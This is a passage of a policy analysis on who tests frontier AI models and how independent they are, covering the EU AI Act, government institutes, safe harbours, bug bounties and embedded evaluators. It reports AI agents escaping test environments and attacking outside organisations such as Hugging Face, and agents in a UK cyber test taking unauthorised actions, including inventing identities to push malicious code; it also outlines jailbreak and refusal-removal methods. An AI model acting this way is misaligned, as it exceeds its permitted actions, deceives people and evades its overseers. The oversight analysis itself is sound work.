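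A developer can object to an expert and give its reasons. The Commission may end the appointment if those reasons "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. This lets the developer expose a real conflict of interest without letting it veto a strict tester.

The Commission can choose experts through an open call, which may produce a standing list for later evaluations, or through a procedure under the EU's financial rules. It can also appoint experts directly from the scientific panel, which Article 68 created to support enforcement. The panel has up to 60 members on renewable two-year terms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission announced the first members on 1 June 2026. At least 80% must come from the EU and its closest European partner countries. A simple majority of the panel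 can issue an alert about a dangerous model. A third of the members can ask the AI Office to request information from a developer, but the Office may decline.

Article 68 requires members to be independent of every developer. Springlex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025) reproduces the more detailed rule that, during their term, members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They serve in a personal capacity and cannot delegate their work.

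The rule does not exclude people for jobs they held before joining the panel. The European Commission's list of members includes Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024 and later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the EU Code. A panel without such people would look more detached but know much less about how developers work. If the Commission asks a member to evaluate a model, it must also apply the 12-month check on contracts.

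### Whether the Commission has used the power

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92. It had started with formal requests for information, which the AI Office first sent in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests covered safety, including developers' use of independent external evaluators.

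After AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said her officials wrote to the companies in early November to ask how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the Commission always starts with information requests and that investigations are possible.

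Four months without an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the Office is reluctant to test, since on the first ground it can do so only after finding the developer's answers insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

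Lawyers also disagree about when the power begins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

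On that reading, the Commission might have to wait for a release before it could test a model that the British institute had examined weeks earlier. Testing after release can still reveal a weak safeguard and lead to a fix, but criminals would have had access to the model in the meantime. If the developer had published the weights, nobody could recall them.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | European Commission |
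|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreement with the developer | Agreement with the developer | Article 92 |
| Who tests | The institute | CAISI and other government experts | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints |
| Access | "Priority technical access", not defined, from Google DeepMind | Often models with reduced or no safeguards | Whatever the evaluation needs, including weights |
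| Testing before release | Yes, in practice | Yes | Doubtful |
| Refusal by the developer | Possible under the Google DeepMind memorandum | Not stated | Punishable by a fine |
| Publication | Not stated | Not stated | Experts have no stated right to publish |

### Changing mandates and national interests

Accountability to the public means that elected governments can change what an institute looks for. CAISI renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST attributes the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The British government has also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

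A government is entitled to set such priorities, but a tester told to concentrate on national security has less reason to examine other risks, such as whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. A new administration could also reverse the emphasis again. A private evaluator with secure funding might study one risk for longer.

Governments also want things from the companies they test. In the same memorandum that promises access to models, Britain and Google DeepMind plan a version of the Gemini chatbot based on England's national curriculum, priority access to scientific tools for British researchers, and support for automated laboratories. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes the safety research as part of Google DeepMind's broader collaboration with the government.

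The two sides recognised part of the problem and agreed that the memorandum would neither help nor harm the company when it competes for government contracts. That protects rival bidders, but it doesn't protect the institute from a minister who would rather not embarrass an important partner. CAISI has a similar double role. It is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI, and it is also meant to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

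The pressure could also make a public tester too harsh. Help Net Security notes that relations between the Commission and the big American developers were already tense, and that the Commission has been pushing for European technological sovereignty. An American company that received a damaging evaluation from Brussels might suspect protectionism. This weakens the claim that a tester who takes no fee has no interest in the result, though it doesn't show that a public institute has altered a finding.

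### Staff and capacity

Public institutes and developers recruit from the same small group of specialists. An official who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be lenient with it, even though the developer pays the institute nothing. Neither the British memorandum nor NIST's announcement mentions a waiting period for staff who move to a developer.

The AI Office is considering the issue for embedded evaluators. The European Commission has invited experts to a workshop in January 2027, where they may discuss cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators. Some engineers would turn down a public job if strict rules kept them out of industry for a year afterwards. Brundage and colleagues already count keeping skilled staff among the problems most governments face.

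Public testers can lose control of a test too. In late July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 cyber tests on agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had internet access and ran without the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, eWeek reports, they took a total of 19 actions that nobody had authorised. One agent invented online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute documented these events and found no harm outside the tests, but they are evidence that a powerful model is not automatically safer in government hands.

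The EU also needs more capacity to test models. The open letter that Uuk summarises points out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and its signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations. The AI Office has made a start by appointing a lead scientific adviser for model testing, but a right to inspect a model's weights is of little use unless the office has enough staff who know how to examine them.

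### Dividing the work between public and private testers

Because public capacity is limited, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine regimes to identify which tests most need a public body. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations of models, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. It would leave most black-box evaluations to a private market under public oversight, along with governance and security audits, which other industries already know how to do.

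They base this division on three features of advanced AI: the severity of the risks, the sensitivity of the information an auditor would see, and the high cost of verifying a developer's claims. A model's weights, for example, are far more sensitive than the minutes of a company's safety meetings.

The division between private and government testers is harder to apply to safeguards. An attack on a chatbot's biological filters may be black-box, because the tester types what a criminal would type, but it is also safety-critical. Stein and colleagues' criteria conflict here, since they assign black-box tests to private firms and safety-critical tests to the government. One reasonable answer is for private teams to search for ordinary ways around the filters, while government testers use helpful-only models, model internals and classified knowledge to judge how dangerous a successful attack would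 be.

Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors more of the work and leave public authorities to set and enforce the rules. They still consider a purely private system inadequate, because audits without public oversight could become "compliance theater". The two sides disagree mainly about who should handle the most sensitive material.

Stein and colleagues add the condition that public bodies must have extensive access to models and facilities. The Commission's regulation comes closest to meeting this condition on paper. UK AISI and CAISI have more testing experience, but they depend on each developer's cooperation.

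The institutes do not claim that they can do all the work themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, presents the shared advice of ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU. The members wrote it for third-party evaluators, whom they call "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI".

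The members advise evaluators on method but do not set a test of independence. They expect some evaluators to work for private firms and advise them to consider the client's business objectives. They recommend, for example, that evaluators adjust their prompts on roughly 70–80% of the test questions and keep the rest for the final score, because a score on questions already used for tuning would be misleading. They also recommend that evaluators record whether a model's safeguards were on or off and describe any attempt to get past them.

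The network also acknowledges that outside evaluators will often be short of money and computing power, and leaves open what they should give up first. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises an answer from France's institute, which suggests that evaluators identify the decision the test will inform, run light tests, and go deeper only if those tests find something.

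The guidance covers automated tests of capability and explicitly excludes red-teaming and other tests of safeguards. The members may address these later, but they plan to focus next on the capabilities of AI agents. A private evaluator testing a developer's safeguards therefore has no shared standard from the network to follow.

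## The view that developers should not choose the testers

In Britain and the United States, even government institutes test a model only by agreement with its developer. Supporters of the fifth view think that no tester working under such an agreement is fully independent, whatever the terms on fees and publication, because the developer can invite a different tester next time. They consider researchers truly independent only if they need nobody's permission to attack a model and publish what they find.

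Computer security has long relied partly on outsiders who look for flaws in released software and report them to the company. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, want AI developers to accept the same kind of scrutiny. They would keep invited testing, but they object to a situation in which only the people a developer has picked may legally test its model.

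### What uninvited testers add

A developer might hire thirty red-teamers who together speak a dozen languages and know a few sciences, but millions of people use the model for purposes that nobody at the company has thought of. Uninvited researchers come closer to the variety of these users. They have found that safeguards can fail when a user writes in a language with little training text or repeatedly tries ordinary persuasion. Others have used the retraining services that developers offer to customers to remove models' refusals without being detected. These discoveries help developers too, although they do not show that a hired team would have missed the same problems.

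Commissioning some tests would also go against a developer's interests. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's co-authors, helped show that the image generator Midjourney had what he and a colleague called a "visual plagiarism problem". A company worried about copyright claims would be unlikely to pay someone to show this.

An uninvited tester has no contract to lose, so she can publish an embarrassing result in the week of a product launch. But she may still have reasons to avoid offending the company. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the safe harbor proposal, the speaker says that less well-connected researchers fear losing their accounts and their chances of a job at the developers.

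### Terms of service, account bans and the law

Developers' terms of service bind customers to usage policies, which typically forbid them to bypass safeguards, whatever their motive. A researcher therefore breaks the rules by asking a chatbot for help with terrorism, even to test whether it would comply. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, points out that neither the US government nor independent researchers can check developers' claims about their internal red-teaming, because the companies do not release evaluations that others could repeat.

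Losing an account is the most immediate risk. After Southen's tests, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account without warning or explanation, and it also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues know of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection also suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot judge how often this happened or whether the companies had good reasons. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

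Two American laws add to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters its computers without authorisation or goes beyond what it authorised. Security researchers have faced claims under this law, and lawyers find it hard to say whether tricking a model with a prompt counts. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and security researchers have had to ask for an exemption from it. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

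These risks influence what people study. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they chose milder attacks over dangerous ones, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own computers without an account that anyone could close. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who do such research, so it leaves out anyone the risks had already driven away.

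### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments by developers, one protecting researchers from lawsuits and the other from account closures, because legal protection is of little use to a researcher whose account the developer can still close.

Under the **legal safe harbour**, a developer promises not to threaten or sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. It treats the research as authorised under computer-crime law, makes no claim under copyright law, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues a researcher, the developer makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

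The technical safe harbour protects a researcher's access. The developer promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, to offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, and to restore accounts that it closed wrongly. It also agrees not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt the company. This does not guarantee access, since a developer could make reasonable efforts and still suspend someone by mistake.

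In return, researchers must stay within the systems the developer has opened to testing, avoid harming users or reading their data, and promptly report what they find. They must then keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Researchers who break these rules lose the protection.

How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends largely on who judges their good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for conventional security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher qualified. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that companies give up this discretion. Under their proposal, a researcher could justify her conduct in court afterwards.

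A developer cannot waive criminal law, however. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover testing whether a chatbot gives bomb-making advice. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidance for AI red-teaming and to legislate where necessary.

### Partial adoption

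OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but left the scope somewhat unclear. According to a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, Cohere was the other partial exception among leading developers. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its API if researchers disclosed weaknesses properly, but it made no explicit legal promise.

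In January 2026, HackerOne, a firm that runs vulnerability programmes for other organisations, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any company can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if third parties sue them. HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone what counts as good faith and not to withdraw protection retroactively. If a company and a researcher disagree, HackerOne says they should consult best practice, but it does not provide anyone to settle the dispute.

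Each company must opt in, and opting in does not widen the list of systems it has opened to testing. A developer could therefore display the safe-harbour badge and still keep its main chatbot off the list. HackerOne's launch announcement mentions Anthropic as a customer but does not name any company that had adopted the new text. The three announced commitments do not expressly include keeping a researcher's account open.

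The EU Code comes closest to the full proposal among official instruments. It includes a safe harbour for evaluators, but the developer selects them. In the United States, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* urges policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority. In 2026, HackerOne was still citing recommendations for an AI exemption from the copyright law.

### Reporting a flaw

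Researchers who have permission to look for flaws also need to know whom to tell when they find one. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a 2024 workshop that conventional security testing has rules for this while AI research has hardly any. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker, he gave the example of a weakness in a model that other companies build into their products. Telling the developer may leave all of those companies unaware. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented "coordinated flaw disclosure", which adapts the software industry's reporting system to AI. It includes a process for settling disputes over whether a behaviour is a flaw. Such disputes arise more often over a chatbot's answers than over a broken password check.

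*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) expanded on the idea. It proposed standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes with legal protection at every major developer, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a version of that shared system. They first compared 12 existing channels for reporting AI flaws. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and some covered only security weaknesses or harm that had already happened. The researchers also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

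Suppose a researcher discovers a phrase that gets four developers' models to answer requests they would normally refuse. At present she may have to find four channels and fill in four different forms. With the FLARE-AI reporting form, she first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form then shows only the relevant questions, six of which are compulsory. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI does not store the report centrally. She can send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once, or download it and handle the disclosure herself.

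The third question is there because merely possessing such material can be a crime, so a well-meaning researcher could break the law by attaching it as evidence. FLARE-AI directs researchers to the proper authorities instead.

The designers consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several recipients have agreed to connect their systems. The designers have not yet measured whether the system leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them faster. It does not require developers to act on the reports they receive. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting unrepaired flaws creates a target for attackers, and that reporting tools do not replace a safe harbour.

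### Public events and bug bounties

In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas attacked chatbots that several developers had supplied. The AI Village, a community of security enthusiasts, organised the event, which brought in people no developer would have hired. But the developers still had to agree to take part, and the public had access for only a few days. Developers have since replaced those models, so the event now matters mainly as a precedent for testing by a crowd.

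Bug bounties can run for much longer. A company pays outsiders who report a weakness, so testers earn more by finding a failure than by missing it, the opposite of the usual worry about paid testers. The testing's independence depends on who may join, which reports the company accepts and whether participants can speak about the testing.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty to public applications. It accepts, for example, attacks in which hidden text takes over a user's AI agent, if the attacks work at least half the time. It also pays for ways to evade account suspensions and other platform controls. But it excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in private campaigns on particular harms.

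One of these campaigns, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), asked participants for a single prompt that would make the model answer five prepared biosafety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI invited a vetted list of specialists and reviewed applications from others. A confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications with the company. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the campaign into a continuing private programme that began with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026).

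Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires a confidentiality agreement but lets participants disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that Anthropic limits the programme to invited people so that it can respond quickly to their reports. Anthropic separately began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks on biological threats.

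Secrecy makes sense for a prompt that unlocks advice on biological weapons, but OpenAI's terms cover much more. A participant who thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected her report could not publish the correspondence to prove it. Supporters of uninvited testing would therefore class a private bounty with contract work. Although the developer pays only for results, it picks the testers, sets the question and controls what they can say.

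### Who has the means to test

Permission is also not enough for a researcher who cannot afford to run the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the November 2026 framework, counts evaluators as independent only if they can choose their methods and publish without undue influence, run and repeat their tests, and keep the work going over time. Undue influence includes pressure from whoever supplies the computers, data or funding. The framework separates authority over a test's design from authority over these resources, since a team can have the first without the second.

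The researchers applied it to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In four, outsiders controlled the resources and all or much of the design, while African participants mostly supplied data, language skills or some of the tasks. In five, African researchers led the design but did not control the resources needed to run or continue the work. The remaining three had more control but little room to grow. Only two projects reached a high level of independence: a grant-funded speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, and a South African project that used university hardware and volunteers. Several of the others relied on free credits from OpenAI, Microsoft or other providers, which expire and need not be renewed. None of the benchmarking projects had documented access to a model before its release.

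Wealth does not fully explain the pattern. The researchers also examined three joint tests by the international network of government institutes. Kenya progressed from annotating answers in Kiswahili to designing new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the reports do not record either Kenya or Canada running a model. In the 2025 test of AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Indian institutes were not members of the network, and Kenya did not control the scoring tools, so the people best placed to notice these errors could do little to correct them.

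The researchers worked from public documents, so they could not tell whether Kenya or Canada chose a smaller role. They admit that the link between resources and independence is partly built into their definitions. Most of the African projects measured what models can do rather than attacking safeguards. Even so, the findings weaken any claim that everyone can scrutinize a public model equally, because a researcher in Kampala who depends on a developer's free credits needs that developer's goodwill as much as an invited tester does.

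### Objections and replies

Uninvited testers see a model only after its release, when criminals can use it too. They usually have black-box access, so when a request fails they often cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter stopped it. Supporters of uninvited testing can reply that the public version is the one criminals attack, and that a developer may have changed it since the private tests. This is a good reason for both kinds of testing. But this reply does not address the problem with downloadable models, which a developer cannot recall once outsiders have found a flaw.

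Crowds also leave gaps, because nobody has to test an unglamorous risk and researchers who fear a ban have reasons to avoid the most serious ones. A developer or regulator can fill these gaps by commissioning tests.

The case for testing without permission is much weaker for dangerous subjects than for bias, privacy, fraud and ordinary ways around a filter. An amateur who persuades a model to describe a pathogen may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct, and if it is, she now has dangerous instructions. For sexual images of children, the test itself can be a crime. A company's safe harbour does not solve these problems. Specialists in secure facilities are better suited to this work, and government testers can add classified knowledge.

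Developers also have trouble telling researchers from attackers, because both may type the same words. A criminal whose account has been closed could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection they propose depends on conduct, such as prompt reporting, which an investigator can check afterwards. Malicious users would gain nothing from it that they do not already have. But a developer that sees someone asking about nerve agents has to decide immediately whether to block the account, before there is any such conduct to review.

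In that situation, they suggest that universities, nonprofits or a public body vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would receive its own access keys, authorise its own people and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Developers that refuse to share control this way could run a transparent appeals process instead.

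Vetting means that researchers still need permission, but from a university rather than the company they are testing. That requirement is reasonable for access to risky material, provided that developers don't choose the universities. Longpre and colleagues warn that a company could accept only a few partners and exclude its critics. They propose that the National AI Research Resource, an American public programme that shares computing power and data with researchers, help form the network of partners.

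## Whether payment and selection by the developer distort findings

A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften a report even if nobody at the developer asks her to. She can do this without lying, for example by calling a working attack "difficult to reproduce", stopping once the obvious methods have failed, or putting the worst result in an appendix. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" An unpaid tester can worry in the same way about losing access to the next model.

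A developer's choice of tester can mislead the public even if every tester is honest. Suppose five firms would each test a biology filter in good faith, and four would call it weak while the fifth would call it adequate. A developer that knows the firms' reputations can hire the fifth, and the public would then read only the most favorable of the five opinions.

Developers and testers also have incentives to get accurate findings. A developer that wants to fix its safeguards before criminals get around them needs an accurate account of their weaknesses, and a tester who hid a serious one would lose credibility if it came out. The pressure from payment and selection therefore probably affects what testers publish more than what they tell the developer in private. The best evidence on how strong this pressure can get comes from pollution control in India.

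### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. The plants in the study chose and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler emissions, and send its report to the plant and the regulator.

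The sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, which was usually less than a proper audit cost.
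- Independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, at the same spots and without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, without the auditors expecting it. Those auditors had reported roughly 85% of readings as within the legal limit, compared with 56% in the re-checks. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of them were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. An auditor who invents readings has good reason to choose values in that range, because they pass without being suspiciously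 low.

Under the reform, the gap between reported and measured compliance shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5, so false passes fell by roughly 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

The researchers tested the reform as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Better auditors joining the reformed system does not explain the results, because firms that worked under both systems (fifteen in the second year) reported more violations at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. Reported pollution also rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing.

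Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on each other. If nobody re-checked their work, auditors could take the higher pay without auditing more accurately. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business despite the re-checks. Proposals for AI often include central payment or outside selection but leave out re-checks and pay for accuracy. The Gujarat results do not show that such a partial reform would work.

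### How much carries over to AI testing

The old Gujarat audit market was unusually bad because plants could buy a report for less than the laboratory work cost, so some auditors presumably measured nothing. AI testers whose reputations depend on detailed technical reports are much less likely to invent results.

But leniency is harder to detect in AI testing than in chimney testing, where a second team can measure the dust. If a red team reports that it found no universal jailbreak in three weeks, the safeguard may be strong, the team may be weak, or the team may have stopped trying. Even if a second team finds a jailbreak, that does not prove the first was dishonest. The Gujarat results may therefore overstate how often AI testers would report something false, but they are little help in estimating how often testers would stop looking too early.

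Credit rating is a closer comparison in one respect, because analysts have to make a judgement rather than just take a reading. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies from 2011. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

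The hope of future business would produce this pattern even without bribery or invented data. Both studies compare existing ratings and are not experiments, so other differences between the teams and agencies may explain part of the pattern.

Max Bazerman and his co-authors have suggested that financial auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An embedded evaluator who spends months in a developer's offices could become involved in the same way. The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, since the same audit firms reported much more truthfully when their incentives changed, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

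The small number of AI developers makes the problem worse. A Gujarat auditor who lost a client could look for another among hundreds of plants, while an AI tester who loses OpenAI as a client loses a large part of the market. Having few testers might help, because each would have a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that argument in principle but point out that even very concentrated American markets have not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

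This evidence justifies presuming that a developer's payment and choice of tester influence published findings. It does not show how large that influence is in AI, where nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment.

### Accenture's business with Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would work inside Anthropic as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Accenture as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such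 work.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, to help companies adopt its Claude models, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff.

Accenture makes money by helping clients use Claude, and a report that Claude's safeguards fail easily could put off those clients. This conflict is probably bigger than the one created by the testing fee, since Accenture is large enough to survive losing a testing contract. Tom's Guide compares Accenture's joint business with Anthropic to the evaluators' open letter, whose signatories would rule out an evaluator that has other significant commercial business with the developer. The joint business seems significant, since it includes a dedicated practice with 30,000 trained staff.

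In The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says it will fund Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the company had already proposed such funding in a policy framework in June. Anthropic also thinks Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models.

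ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's fee, but it would still have an interest in Claude's reputation. Accenture could reduce this conflict by keeping the testers' pay, promotion and management separate from the joint business group and publishing how it does so. An evaluator with no Claude business could then repeat the most important tests.

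### METR's refusal of payment

METR, a nonprofit, says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It told CNBC that it accepted no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so with this funding it can displease a developer without endangering its finances.

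But METR still needs developers to give it access to their models. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text, as Tom's Guide notes. Anthropic had no fee to withhold during that review, but it could have decided not to invite METR to test the next model.

METR staff helped to write the August report on the Hugging Face attack, which was embarrassing for OpenAI, but OpenAI still chose METR in November as one of its four outside assessors. METR has also been investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. These cases are limited evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that developers drop testers who criticise them. But METR is the best-known tester in the field, and OpenAI would have faced awkward questions if it had dropped METR so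 soon. A small, little-known team might be treated differently.

### Goodfire and other evaluators with products

Goodfire, another of the four assessors, makes an interpretability platform, software for studying what happens inside a model, which its researchers will use at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the main objective is to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

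Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models and systems and will use that access to fix unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI says its assessors' access lets them "pursue independent evaluations" and find failures its staff had not expected. Both could be right about the value of the work. thezvi considers all four assessors credible.

Goodfire will be demonstrating its own product to OpenAI, which might want to keep using it. This gives Goodfire a reason to please OpenAI no matter who pays for the first phase, and ITPro does not report who does. Helping OpenAI debug a training run is also closer to consulting than to testing. If Goodfire later had to evaluate the finished model, it would be judging a model it had helped to fix.

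Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which creates a conflict of interest for the magazine too.

Venture capital can also pay for evaluation. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year, its chief executive told CNBC. The money lets it hire without waiting for a developer's fee, but its investors will expect sales. Its independence will depend partly on whether the buyers are AI developers or companies choosing between their models.

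### Donors and shared staff

Bak-Coleman, responding to the evaluators' open letter, argues that donations also create dependence. He says that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities pay for evaluators that call themselves independent, and that people move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked as a policy adviser at OpenAI and at a charitable funder, Longview Philanthropy.

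Bak-Coleman compares this structure to a hypothetical one in the oil industry, in which evaluators take money from a charity funded by investors in BP and Shell. He is criticising the structure, not individuals' motives, and he thinks public trust depends on how it looks from outside. He therefore thinks it would miss the point to reply, as he expects some will, that some donors have given away their AI shares and that former employees have sold theirs.

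David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has similarly questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responded in The Straits Times that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This answers the criticism that developers pay for its work, but it does not fully answer Bak-Coleman's, because an investor who is not an executive could still donate.

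METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes with approval. Staff must write down the details of any potential conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. He doubts that the evaluators as a group would pass this test.

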